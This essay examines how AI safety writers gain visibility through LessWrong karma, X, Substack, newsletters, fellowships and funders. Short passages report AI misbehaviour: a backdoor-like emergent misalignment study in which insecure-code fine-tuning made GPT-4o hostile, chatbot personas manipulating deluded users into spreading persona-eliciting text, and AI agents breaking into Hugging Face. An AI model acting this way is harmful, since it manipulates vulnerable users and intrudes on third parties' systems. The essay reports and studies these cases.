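Starting from a much weaker AI adds more doublings, but the total still can't exceed 60 months. The critic Peter Johnson complained that, under this trend, even a sloth with an abacus would reach human-level AI within a few years. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had implemented the trend crudely, but replied that the trend wouldn't apply to such a weak starting point. It had also relied more on a second forecast, which this problem affected much less.

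Kokotajlo explained in further answers on the forum that his team chose 2027 from his own earlier estimate and a crude early model, then wrote the story and the supporting research in parallel. By publication, 2027 was still the single year he thought most likely, but his median had moved to 2028. The team had put this in a footnote and hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it.

Forum critics therefore caught something that a very large private review had missed. Their criticism came too late to affect the launch, and most of the website's 5 million visitors probably never saw it.

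### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues posted their paper on emergent misalignment to arXiv in February 2025. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without saying so. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, about 20 percent of the time on a set the researchers had picked. The effect mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

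Owain Evans, the senior author, announced the result in a thread on X. The team posted a summary on LessWrong at almost the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the timing whether votes helped the paper spread. The forum post could have gained votes from people who saw the thread, while also leading forum readers to share the thread. One co-author, Nathan Labenz, hosts The Cognitive Revolution, through which the paper could also reach podcast listeners.

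Habryka said that LessWrong users discussed emergent misalignment a lot in 2025 and attributed this to high-profile research from the big AI companies. Betley and Evans don't work at one, so he presumably meant follow-up studies as well. If he's right, research published elsewhere was driving discussion on the forum.

*Nature* published a version of the paper in January 2026, about eleven months after it appeared on arXiv. By then, many other researchers had built on it. People outside the field could tell from the journal publication that referees had checked the work, which they couldn't tell from a high score on LessWrong.

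### Amodei's essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with him and promised to match his commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, the news agency ANI reported that month. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". It's hard to see what votes on LessWrong could have added, since the heads of rival companies answered because of who Amodei is and what Anthropic might do.

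His earlier essays followed a similar path. On his own website, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving tree. He released "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 20,000 words, on 26 January 2026. The next day, Fortune published Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, which called the essay a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings.

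LessWrong's users also discussed the January essay. In the thread under *On the Adolescence of Technology*, one commenter objected to Amodei's claim that some pessimists quietly assume a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, saying that people had argued carefully for that conclusion. Fortune's readers were unlikely to see an objection like this, but Amodei's colleagues might, since Habryka says a substantial fraction of Anthropic's leadership reads or writes on LessWrong.

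### Lopez's forum post

Lopez went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had developed delusions. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she concluded that "LLM-induced psychosis" was the wrong name for most of what she found. She described chatbot personas that got users to write manifestos, campaign for AI rights and pass on text that could bring out a similar persona in other chats.

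Her post is the best example of the forum's continuing power. Lopez had no company behind her, and as far as the post shows, no famous host or newsletter launched it. A narrated version more than 40 minutes long soon followed. Three weeks after she posted it, ArnoldIT's *What Is the Best AI?* (2025) summarized it on a technology blog. The summary described the chatbots as programmed by people to form relationships, missing the possibility Lopez discussed that the behaviour emerged without anyone designing it.

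One small blog is weak evidence that a work has spread, but there is better evidence of her standing within the field. A later forum post, *Persona Parasitology*, called hers the "definitive post on the phenomenon" and used ideas from biology to predict how such personas might behave. Building on her research in this way is a stronger sign of approval than an upvote.

Votes probably helped Lopez's post spread, because a post with a high score stays on the front page while people are deciding what to read and share. But the subject was unusually strange, and people were already worried about chatbots and mental health, so a post about it might have spread from Substack or Reddit too.

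All four works are well known, so they can't show how many good posts LessWrong's voters left with low karma. Someone could find out by asking specialists to judge a few hundred randomly chosen posts, including some with very low karma, without seeing the karma or the author's name.

### What cross-posting adds

Many writers now publish on their own site and put a copy on the forum. LessWrong, for example, copies Zvi Mowshowitz's posts from his blog and links to the original. He doesn't have to write a separate version or persuade his subscribers to visit the forum.

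His subscribers get every post by email, so he loses only some forum readers when LessWrong's voters ignore one. An unknown writer who posts only on LessWrong could lose nearly the whole audience.

Mowshowitz still benefits from forum votes, because users who can't keep up with everything he writes can use karma to choose which posts to read. The score isn't an independent judgement, though, because some voters were already his fans.

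The comments are probably more useful to him, since specialists who would never subscribe to his newsletter can correct him there. But discussion of a single post may be split between Substack, WordPress and LessWrong, and someone who follows only one will miss part of it.

LessWrong also keeps Mowshowitz's posts in a searchable archive alongside other people's work on the same subject, which matters most for posts that remain useful after the week's news is over. He has a large audience of his own but evidently still wants the forum to survive. He has named Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, as his top choice for donations, while disclosing that his writing appears on the site and that he has long known the people who run it.

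Plenty of research appears only on the forum. In its 2024 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure claimed that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. It gave no count, and people will disagree about what is high-quality. A good example from the appeal is "What Failure Looks Like", one of Paul Christiano's most influential essays, which he published only on the Alignment Forum even though he has his own alignment blog.

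Work that starts on the forum can also become standard elsewhere without being published in a journal. One researcher recalled watching David Bau, a well-known professor of AI interpretability, introduce students to the field with a LessWrong post about the "logit lens". The logit lens is a way to read a language model's guess about the next word at each stage of its processing. The post appeared under the pseudonym nostalgebraist, so a famous name or employer can't explain its success.

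### The Inkhaven comparison

In November 2025, posts by writers at the Inkhaven residency averaged nearly twice as much karma on LessWrong as everyone else's. They made up 28 percent of the month's posts and received about 42 percent of its karma.

About 5.2 percent of Inkhaven posts reached the month's top 20, compared with 1.7 percent of other posts, so an Inkhaven post was about three times as likely to get there. Habryka had inferred from Inkhaven's 11 places in the top 20 that it was only about twice as likely.

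He thought the scores showed that Inkhaven posts were better on average. That may well be true, but selection could explain much of the gap. The residents were keen enough on writing to spend a month on it, and they posted only a small share of their work to LessWrong, presumably the pieces they thought would suit it. The comparison group includes everything other users posted, some of it by people new to the site.

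The event's novelty probably raised the scores too. LessWrong's readers had heard about the house full of people trying to publish daily, and many residents wrote about the experience. The residents also lived and worked together, so they knew about each other's posts and could vote for them. Such votes would not be improper, but they would make the scores a worse guide to what other readers thought.

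One reader gave a reason to think the posts really were better. They found September's top posts uninspired and said they catered to the lowest common denominator on LessWrong, while November's covered a much wider range of subjects. This is one person's taste, and a fairer test would compare each resident's November scores with their scores in the months before and after, which would at least remove differences between writers.

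The residents were also selected before voters saw any of this work. The residency gave them time, company and a reason to finish things, and votes then distributed attention among the finished pieces. An equally good writer who couldn't spend a month in Berkeley had none of that help, though about half of the residents needed financial assistance.

### The two career surveys

In 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed people working on catastrophic risks about what had influenced them. About 200 people had answered a similar survey in 2020. That year, the funder also estimated how much each programme had spent per "impact point", giving more weight to people whose work it expected to matter more.

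| Programme | Dollars per impact point, 2020 |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a summer programme for school students | 9 |
| LessWrong since its relaunch | 46 |
| 80,000 Hours | 88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, including the EA Forum | 223 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | 273 |

By this estimate, LessWrong was about twice as cost-effective as 80,000 Hours. The table is an incomplete ranking because Open Philanthropy chose the organisations partly by whether it could easily get their budgets, and Lightcone Infrastructure left out one that had asked not to appear. The estimate also didn't count volunteers' time, which SPARC relied on heavily.

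The 2023 results that Lightcone published had no cost estimates, so Habryka divided the number of people who named each programme among their top influences by its budget. He got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone, including LessWrong, and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He called the calculation an abuse of numbers, and the difference means very little. Open Philanthropy had rounded its counts to the nearest five, and rounding alone could put Lightcone anywhere from about 6.2 to 7.4.

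A more serious limit is that both surveys were by invitation, so they would have missed someone who tried LessWrong, disliked it and went into another field. Eli Rose, who works on these grants, acknowledged that the survey favoured people such programmes had helped. He also doubted that its questions had captured harmful effects well. The same funder chose whom to invite, weighted their answers in 2020 and had paid for several of the programmes.

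Rose still thought the surveys were good evidence that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had affected many careers. That seems right, because enough people answered to show that the influence was common within this group. But the surveys included no questions about votes. A respondent who named LessWrong may have found an important post on the front page or through a friend's link.

### Admission

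The forums now have little control over who can publish AI safety work. Kokotajlo and Amodei published on their own websites, and Betley and colleagues published on arXiv. If LessWrong's moderators had rejected Lopez's post, she could have put it on Substack the same day, though perhaps hardly anyone would have read it there.

Writers could already reach readers without forum votes before 2022. Anyone could start a blog, and Alexander built a large following on his. The harder step now is getting help from someone who already has an audience, such as an interview with Patel or an introduction in a popular newsletter. Forum voters don't decide who gets that help, although hosts and newsletter writers may notice a good forum post.

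### Ranking

LessWrong's votes still affect what its regular users see, including research that appears only there. They have very little direct effect on what people see on X, YouTube or Substack, where AI 2027 and Amodei's essays reached much larger audiences.

Each reader in the forum's smaller audience may matter more. Habryka expects most of LessWrong's impact to come from a very small number of important decision-makers who learn something there. He has also claimed that its ideas clearly influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Much of his evidence concerns people who encountered those ideas years ago, such as Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. It supports the view that the forum once reached people who later became powerful, but not that current votes decide what those people read.

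LessWrong could check how often posts earn votes before they spread elsewhere by publishing hourly karma for its most popular posts alongside the number of visitors arriving from other sites. If most of these posts had high scores before the outside visitors came, that would be decent evidence that voters had picked them out. If the visitors came first, the votes would mostly reflect success elsewhere.

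### Certification

High karma can still help an unknown writer get specialists to take a piece seriously, but journalists give more weight to publication in *Nature* or to credentials such as Kokotajlo's old job at OpenAI.

Once specialists have read a piece, they also have better evidence of its quality than karma. They can see whether its predictions came true, whether critics found a serious mistake, and whether other researchers use it. Forums are good at producing this evidence because criticism stays attached to the work, as it did with AI 2027.

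Habryka once tested karma with a simulated portfolio that followed investment advice from any LessWrong comment with more than 40 karma. It made 80 percent in its first year, and half of that came from betting against one company, Nikola, after a user criticized the company. He then put half of the portfolio into options and forgot about them, and they expired worthless.

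## Who gains and who loses visibility

Being known matters in AI safety partly because employers can read what applicants have written in public. Good posts could be enough to get noticed on the forums, but on X, Substack and YouTube a famous employer, an existing following or a funder helps much more. This has helped people who work at AI companies and people who were already well known. Newcomers have more places to publish than before, but also many more people to compete with.

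### Laboratory staff

On 8 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X and explained his safety concerns in a thread. The post had over 100 million views within two days, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), and 173 million by 25 September, according to Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). Even if the average viewer saw it ten times, it reached about four times as many people as visited LessWrong in all of 2025.

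Another Anthropic employee then said the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade was greater than 10 percent. His statement set off weeks of news coverage, probably largely because of his employer, since forum users had published similar estimates for years without getting that attention. The timing also helped, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July and politicians were already worried.

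A company controls what appears on its blog, and working for one can also keep people quiet in other ways. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released interviews with current and former laboratory employees about the risk of extinction. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that such interviews mostly feature former employees. He says cultural pressure discourages current employees from talking, and some also lack permission. Employees may therefore get the most attention on this subject by leaving.

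Some laboratory employees do speak up. In July, more than 1,000 endorsed the idea of pacing AI development, according to Johnston. But hardly anyone becomes known by signing a list that long, whereas Coxon became famous in a day through his thread.

Companies can also buy an audience. OpenAI acquired TBPN, a live technology show popular with AI insiders, for a rumoured "low hundreds of millions" of dollars.

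### People who were already well known

Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon resigned, Soares went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came. They asked basic questions, such as how much time they had. Mowshowitz also says that reading the book made Congressman Greg Casar worried about extinction.

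A viral post by one person can bring a lot of attention to another. Coxon made lawmakers want answers, and they went to someone who already had a book and an organisation behind him. A forum user with equally good answers would have been much harder for a congressional office to find.

Executives gain visibility even more easily. Mark Zuckerberg returned to posting on X this year after barely using his account since 2009, and he didn't need to earn upvotes first. But fame among AI enthusiasts on X reaches only a limited audience. Axios calls them a tiny part of the site's users, and X had fewer daily mobile users than Threads in January 2026.

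### Brooks's map of AI discussion on X

*AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* (Brooks and Dupuis, 2025) describes how Matt Brooks, who had also ranked the EA Forum's writers, tried to find out who gets attention from people who discuss AI on X. He started with about 50 accounts that he considered firmly focused on high-quality discussion of AI, and kept adding more using data on who follows whom. He gave each account a PageRank-style authority score based on its followers.

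Brooks used an AI model to score how relevant each account's last 1,000 posts were to AI, which kept out people who were merely popular. He listed organisations separately and removed anyone with more than 300,000 followers. He collected up to 1,000 posts from each of the top 740 or so accounts, all posted after 1 March 2023, for a total of about 400,000. He had AI summarise each person's views and used the summaries to sort the accounts into five groups.

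| Brooks's name for the group | What its members think | What they favour |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, but good engineering and institutions can make it safe | Tests for dangerous abilities, company safety policies and audits |
| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence will kill everyone by default | An international halt to development |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | Scaling up current methods leads to human-level AI | Building it first and solving safety problems along the way |
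| Open Source Democratizers | The main danger is a few closed companies controlling AI | Public release of models, with laws on how people use them |
| Paradigm Skeptics | Current methods won't lead to human-level AI, but they already do harm | More attention to present harms and other approaches to AI |

The choice of the first 50 accounts strongly affects the scores. A professor of computer security with 20,000 followers, nearly all of them other academics, would never enter Brooks's growing network if nobody already in it followed the professor. Someone with 2,000 followers, 30 of whom are among the first 50 accounts, would probably score well. A high score therefore partly means that people Brooks respects follow the account.

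The 300,000-follower limit removes people such as Musk and Altman, whose posts far more users see. Brooks thought such accounts were too popular to be informative about a niche. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to find experts' experts, but it means the ranking can't show who is most visible on X.

Using AI to label people's views causes other problems. A person who fears extinction and also wants companies to release their models fits two of the five groups. The model can also misread jokes, which are common on X. Niki Dupuis had this problem in his half of the project, which used GPT-5 to extract claims about AI from posts on Bluesky and Truth Social, two smaller social networks. GPT-5 sometimes cited a sarcastic post as evidence for the opposite of what the writer meant.

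In the same half, Dupuis also wrote that 64 percent of the Bluesky claims were very negative about AI, but a reader pointed out that his own chart had 64 percent as somewhat negative and 15 percent as very negative. Dupuis replied that the work was fairly low-effort and exploratory. Brooks's five groups are best taken as a rough guide to the opinions on X, but they're poor evidence of how many people hold each one.

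His list of the most-linked AI websites, which combines links from X, Substack, LessWrong and the EA Forum, is easier to interpret. OpenAI's site came first, followed by Hugging Face's and Anthropic's. The programmer Simon Willison's blog was fourth and the Alignment Forum fifth, ahead of Google DeepMind's site. Seven of the top 30 were blogs by one or two people, including two by Scott Alexander. Individuals can evidently still compete with companies for links, though most of these writers had large audiences long before ChatGPT.

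The Alignment Forum's high rank is less impressive than it looks, because Brooks counted links from LessWrong, its sister site. The company sites' ranks are also hard to interpret, since a link to OpenAI might lead to a research paper or a product page.

### Academics outside the forums

The only site in Brooks's top 30 with a university address belongs to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which works on policy. The list understates academics' visibility because it leaves out arXiv, where many of them post their papers, and because a link to a company's site may lead to work with academic co-authors.

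Academics can now reach people in AI safety without learning the forums' customs. A large account on X can spread their papers. Weissburg and colleagues found that papers shared by two such accounts got more citations than similar papers. Academics also know how to get work through peer review, which gives them an advantage under arXiv's new rule on position papers. An independent forum writer with an equally good argument may never have submitted anything to a journal.

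Academics usually publish more slowly than companies, and they sometimes need a company's invitation to be heard. For example, Dehaene and Naccache's comments on Claude reached many AI researchers because Anthropic had asked the two to write them.

Academics who worry more about AI's present harms than about extinction may find a better audience outside the field's usual channels. Brooks and Dupuis report that Bluesky users mostly ridiculed AI safety concerns. Truth Social users were more divided, and some cited Yudkowsky, Soares and AI 2027 in good faith. Dupuis was less sure of the Truth Social result because he had much less data from that site.

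### Dean Ball and policy writers

Dean Ball went from starting a newsletter to working in the White House in about fifteen months. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he spent the first ten years of his career at policy think tanks, then quit his job to write about AI full time. He launched his Substack, Hyperdimensional, in January 2024. In April 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser and helped shape the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

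Ball left that August. ExecutiveGov's *Dean Ball Appointed Senior Fellow at Foundation for American Innovation* reported that he would join the think tank and continue the newsletter. In June 2026 he told Axios that he was going to OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). His announcement, in Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*, gave 6 July as his first day.

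Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, called Ball living proof that a talented newcomer can reach the highest levels of influence in as little as a year. Ball was new to AI, but he already had ten years of experience and contacts in policy. He had also been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, according to MeriTalk's *OSTP taps Dean Ball as senior AI emerging tech advisor*. That career alone could explain his appointment.

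The newsletter may have helped. In an interview with Statecraft, Ball said that power in the White House often goes to whoever seems to know the subject, because senior staff need advice immediately and the chief of staff looks only about ten days ahead. More than a year of public essays would have let officials quickly see what he knew and whether they agreed with him. But he was explaining who has influence after being hired, and people may be hired for quite different reasons.

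The newsletter could also have helped indirectly, by making him more attractive as a fellow to the think tanks from which the White House then recruited. One career is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. Many people with similar backgrounds write policy newsletters and never get such an offer, and their experience would be a better guide to a beginner's chances.

Ball lost some of the benefit of being independent when he moved to OpenAI. In July he posted on X that the administration would eventually choose to make Chinese AI models legally risky to use. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether he was promoting rules that would protect his new employer from competition. Ball said he hadn't meant that it was a good idea. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, then called him the industry's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios'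 *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Michael could have insulted Ball when he worked at a think tank, but Sacks's question would have made much less sense then.

### Critics of AI safety

People who think AI safety is a scam or a cult would have had trouble getting past LessWrong's moderators, let alone its voters. On X they can reach a large audience immediately, and some of these people are very powerful. In September 2026 Donald Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

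Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from the weeks around Coxon's resignation, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One was to call effective altruism a doomer cult, and another was to link AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the AI industry supports. Others belonged to commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as hype.

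Johnston writes for Model Republic, an outlet of The Midas Project, which campaigns for AI safety and transparency. He searched for people making particular attacks, so he would have missed critics who made more careful arguments. The study is good evidence that industry-linked accounts were very active in the backlash, but it can't show what share of all criticism on X came from them, or that the other critics were insincere.

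Money has bought some of this visibility. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found over 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts didn't mention a sponsor. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* points out that nothing conclusively links Nvidia to the campaigns.

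WIRED had separately found marketing agencies offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, which relays WIRED's investigation, names the nonprofit Build American AI as the sponsor. The nonprofit has links to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group whose backers include technology executives. OpenAI denied any corporate connection to either group and denied giving them money. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that some influencers turned the offer down because they didn't want to mix political messages with posts about family life.

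### Newcomers and the programmes that pay them

AI safety funders also pay for videos, newsletters and journalism. A fellowship can now introduce an unknown person to people in the field, as good comments on a forum post used to do.

The Frame Fellowship chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants and brought them to San Francisco for eight weeks in early 2026. One of its founders reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the fellows made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. That is an average of about 27,000 views per piece, though a few popular pieces may account for most of the views. About 60 percent of the fellows (six or seven people) then got funding or contracts from organisations such as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI. The founder was raising money for a second cohort,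 so had good reason to present the first as a success.

In July 2026, nearly 60 people moved to Berkeley for a month-long camp called Plz Don't Kill Us, which MIRI partly funded. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes some of them as experienced creators and many as first-timers. Anyone who didn't post a video of at least 15 seconds by midnight had to leave.

| Programme | Who takes part | What they receive | What they have to publish |
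|---|---|---|---|
| Frame Fellowship | Creators interested in AI safety | Funding, a studio and mentors | Content about AI safety |
| Plz Don't Kill Us | New and experienced creators | Free lodging for a month | A short video every day, on any subject |
| FLI's Digital Media Accelerator | Creators, ideally with a following | Funding for videos, podcasts or newsletters | Content about AI risk, with the funding disclosed |
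| Build American AI's China campaign | Lifestyle influencers | Offers of $5,000 a video | Videos that follow suggested talking points |

These programmes are less open to complete unknowns than they seem. For its *Digital Media Accelerator*, the Future of Life Institute is keen on creators who "already have a following". One person who sought funding on Manifund to take part in Frame had already run several social media pages with more than 50,000 followers each. Such people may be new to AI safety, but they know how to get attention online. A shy student with a good idea about interpretability would probably do better on LessWrong.

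A cheaper plan would spread the money more widely. The person leading Frame asked donors on Manifund for $55,000 to pay 100 creators for about 275 videos, and expected 11 to 14 million views. Each video would earn its creator about $200, a twenty-fifth of what the agencies offered for videos about China. That might pay a beginner for an afternoon's work, but it is too little for anyone to quit a job.

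### How much influence funders get

Funders can decide who has time to post well, though they can't stop anyone from posting. According to figures in Abramovitch and Chen's study, one funder, Coefficient Giving, provided nearly two-thirds of the $4.4 million that funded Rational Animations' videos.

Some funders also favour certain messages. Since September 2026, FLI has prioritised content about the race to replace workers, harmful incidents and losing control of advanced AI. Frame plans to place some of its next fellows inside AI safety organisations to amplify those organisations' messages. Abramovitch and Chen's formula gives a video a lower score if the evaluator disagrees with its message, though Abramovitch didn't think his scores should cause large changes in funding. Creators who hope for a grant can easily work out which messages funders prefer.

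The organisers of Plz Don't Kill Us took almost the opposite approach, repeatedly telling participants that they didn't have to post about AI. The organisers thought pressure to impress the mentors would produce dull, insincere videos. They still hoped to benefit later. One organiser, who works for MIRI, said it was valuable to know creators with large audiences whom they could call on if needed.

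The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes a harsher charge about journalism. It calls the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's funding of reporters an influence operation by Tarbell's donors, who include Coefficient Giving. Tarbell, which publishes Transformer, pays for fellows to work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg and TIME. It also gives reporters grants that, according to The Dossier, average more than $7,600 an article and can reach $20,000. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a related accusation about groups that warn of AI's dangers.

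The size of the grants doesn't prove much, since a good investigation can take weeks and newspapers have little money. It would be more damaging if funders had changed articles or reporters had dropped stories that embarrassed the funders. But a funder can also influence coverage by paying only for reporters who already think AI is dangerous. Readers should want to know who paid, and that applies at least as much to the influencers who hid their sponsors.

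### Forum regulars

People whose standing rests mostly on karma have probably lost the most visibility, at least relative to others. Even a LessWrong user with very high karma starts on X with no followers and on Substack with no subscribers. According to Transformer's reporter, the hope behind Plz Don't Kill Us was that a few seconds of fame might influence public debate more than fifteen years of blogging on LessWrong.

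Forum regulars still have influence over people in the field, including some who decide what to fund. Abramovitch and Chen also posted their study of YouTubers on the EA Forum, where it got 194 karma and creators disputed its numbers in the comments. Frame's founder used the same forum to look for applicants, staff and donors. Hardly any of the videos' millions of viewers will read those threads, but a regular who spots a tenfold error in a creator's viewing figures could affect who gets the next grant.

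The regulars who have done best outside the forums usually have their own sites too. Mowshowitz, Alexander and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith all have blogs in Brooks's top 30 and have posted on LessWrong. All three were already popular writers, so starting a blog may not do the same for others.

### Whether one group can still exclude people

Having several channels makes it much harder for any one group to silence someone. arXiv rejected Nanda's work on grokking twice, but people could still read it on the forum. A critic whom LessWrong limits to one comment a day can post many times a day on X. Coxon didn't need Anthropic's approval to publish his thread, and the company couldn't have kept people from sharing it.

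Withholding help from someone is easier than silencing them, and much of the help comes from organisations that work closely together. Lightcone runs LessWrong, helped build AI 2027's website, and owns the campus that hosted Inkhaven and Plz Don't Kill Us. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of Transformer and Rational Animations. Austin Chen works at Manifund, co-founded Frame and helped write the study that ranked YouTubers. If a few people in this circle think a newcomer's work is poor, the newcomer may lose a grant, a place to stay and an introduction to a podcast host at the same time, even if nobody coordinates against them.

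Other sources of money weaken this circle's influence. Advertisers pay for most of Patel's podcast, readers support many newsletters, and the industry's political groups will pay people who want to argue the other side. But advertisers and subscribers mostly pay writers who already have an audience, so beginners who can't afford months of unpaid work depend much more on the few programmes that support people without one.
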